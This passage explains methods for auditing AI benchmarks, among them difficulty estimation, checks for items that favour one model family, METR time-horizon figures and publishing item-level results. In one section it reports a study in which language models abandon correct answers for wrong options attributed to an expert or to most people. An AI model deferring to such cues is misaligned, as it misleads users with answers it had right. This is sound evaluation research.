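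Paquin and Jain tested this on MMLU by estimating difficulties separately from two generations of models. The early group had 99 models, such as Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, and the recent group had 606, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83. If the true difficulties were identical, random error in the estimates would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.97. Two random halves of the full collection of models gave a correlation of 0.99.

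Question difficulty is therefore largely, but not completely, the same for early and recent models. Dividing 0.83 by 0.97 gives a correlation of 0.86 between the true difficulties, which leaves about a quarter of their variance unshared. The difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24 on the audit's scale, so predicting a question's difficulty for recent models from its difficulty for early models would give an error of roughly 1.1 units.

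Averaging over 200 random questions shrinks this error to about 0.08 units, which is small enough to ignore in most comparisons. The error doesn't shrink if the questions that recent models find unusually easy are concentrated at one level. Difficulties from older networks are therefore safer for correcting chance differences between sets than for correcting a curve when the questions' subject matter changes with the level.

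Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give a direct reason to expect differences between training regimes in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They applied the one-parameter model to the answers of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six collections, then divided each collection into ten groups from easiest to hardest. The scale also worked for Qwen3 models, whose answers were not used in the estimates. Their accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

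They then trained seven language models on one difficulty group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of neighbouring difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. Sometimes a model did worse on distant groups than before training. A network trained on easy questions may therefore improve only on easy ones, which would make the difference in difficulty between easy and hard questions larger for it than for a network trained on hard questions. If a tester placed easier questions at the weak levels and harder ones at the strong levels, the questions alone would make the first network's curve steeper.

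Human judgement is a poor substitute for difficulties estimated from networks, at least for these questions. Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates with school grades, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the lengths of questions and answers. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (0.49), but hardly at all in MATH, a harder set (−0.08). Longer answers tended to accompany harder questions in MATH (0.56) but easier ones in MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU (−0.28).

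METR's timings measure difficulty more directly than school grades do, and success does fall as its tasks take people longer. But the scale depends on the tasks and the people timed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that horizons can differ by a large factor between task domains and between reference groups of people.

### Finding items that favour one group of networks

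Comparing raw scores isn't enough to find such items, since one group may simply be better at everything. The Mantel–Haenszel method compares networks of similar ability:

1. Sort the networks into bands by their overall ability.
2. Within each band, count the right and wrong answers to the item from each group of networks.
3. Combine the bands into one odds ratio.

In each band, let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers from the first group, c and d those from the second, and n the total. The combined ratio is

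Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

Suppose that in one band, 18 of 30 networks from the first group and 8 of 20 from the second answer correctly. The ratio for this band is (18 × 12) / (12 × 8) = 2.25, so the odds of a correct answer are over twice as high in the first group at equal overall ability. A combined ratio near 1 means that the item is about equally hard for networks of the same overall ability in either group.

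Paquin and Jain used this method to compare other model families with Llama in ten bands of ability. They found a moderate or large difference on 30% of MMLU questions for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. The share was over 7 percentage points higher among science and mathematics questions than among the rest. The 1,000 models include many near-copies and come from only about 50 combinations of family and size, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Still, a tester who filled one level with mathematics and another with history could easily favour one family.

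The check requires answers to all the items under the same conditions. If an item appears only at a strong noise level and one group does unusually well on it, the cause could be the item or that group's resistance to noise.

When comparing only a few networks, a tester can leave out one kind of item and see whether the comparison changes. METR left out the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from a handful of long machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation problems like these.

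### Questions in English and four Indian languages

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) faced the identification problem in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, where each language is a level. They gave four language models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Their main measure is the share of initially correct answers that switch to that wrong option.

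Comparisons between sentences are sound because the questions and the wrong options are the same. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert changed 41.1% of the correct answers, while attributing it to most people changed 12.5%.

The comparison between languages is much weaker because the English and Indic samples are not translations of each other. The 1,000 English questions came from MMLU-Pro, and the 4,000 questions in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu came from IndicMMLU-Pro. When no misleading sentence was added, the models answered 62% of the English questions correctly and 48% of the Indic ones. Models switched more often on difficult questions, so a higher switching rate in the Indic languages could be due to harder questions.

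Ravikiran and Vohra therefore sorted the questions by difficulty. For each model, they counted how many of the other three had answered a question correctly without a misleading sentence. Leaving out the model under test meant that its own answer did not determine the group. The switching rates were:

| Other models correct | English | Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6.6% | 16.1% |
| None | 27.8% | 44.8% |

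In the middle group, where one or two of the others were correct, the Indic rate was 9.6 points higher. The samples therefore still differ at each difficulty level, although the English figure for the hardest questions is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 13.9% to 41.7%.

They nevertheless did not claim that language causes models to switch, because the samples still differ in subject, origin, answer options and translation, and three models give only a coarse measure of difficulty. The results also vary between models. GPT-5.4 switched less often in Hindi (5.2%) than in English (11.2%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched more often in Tamil (24.0%) than in English (3.8%).

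The sorting may also remove part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure, because it matches questions by their difficulty in their own languages. If Tamil itself makes questions harder for these models, a Tamil question that all three answer correctly probably has simpler content than an English one that they all answer correctly. Questions translated into all five languages would provide anchors, and Ravikiran and Vohra say that isolating the effect of language would need a matched set of this kind.

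### Publishing the result for each item

These adjustments cannot be made from average scores alone. Estimating difficulties, finding anchors that behave oddly and checking for items that favour one network all require a record of which items each network answered correctly. Kordi and colleagues could use thousands of models only because a public leaderboard had kept such records.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish these records by default, including the item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Every test run already produces them, so the extra work is mainly storing and formatting them. The paper introduces OpenEval, a shared collection of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so difficulty estimates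 will be more reliable for some datasets than for others.

Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. A tester can reduce this risk by releasing each item's results under a code number, without the text. METR keeps the prompts and solutions of most of its tasks private but publishes data on the models' results. But without the text, outsiders can't check the labels or work out why an item favours one network.

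The audit of misleading sentences is an example of what averages leave out. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so a small switching rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often a harmless extra sentence produces the same switch. When the misleading sentence attributed a wrong option to another AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted that option in only 1.3% of cases, which could be ordinary variation. Ravikiran and Vohra tested a harmless sentence on every question and stored the answers, but did not report how often it produced the same switch. Another researcher with the answers to each question could calculate this without rerunning the models.
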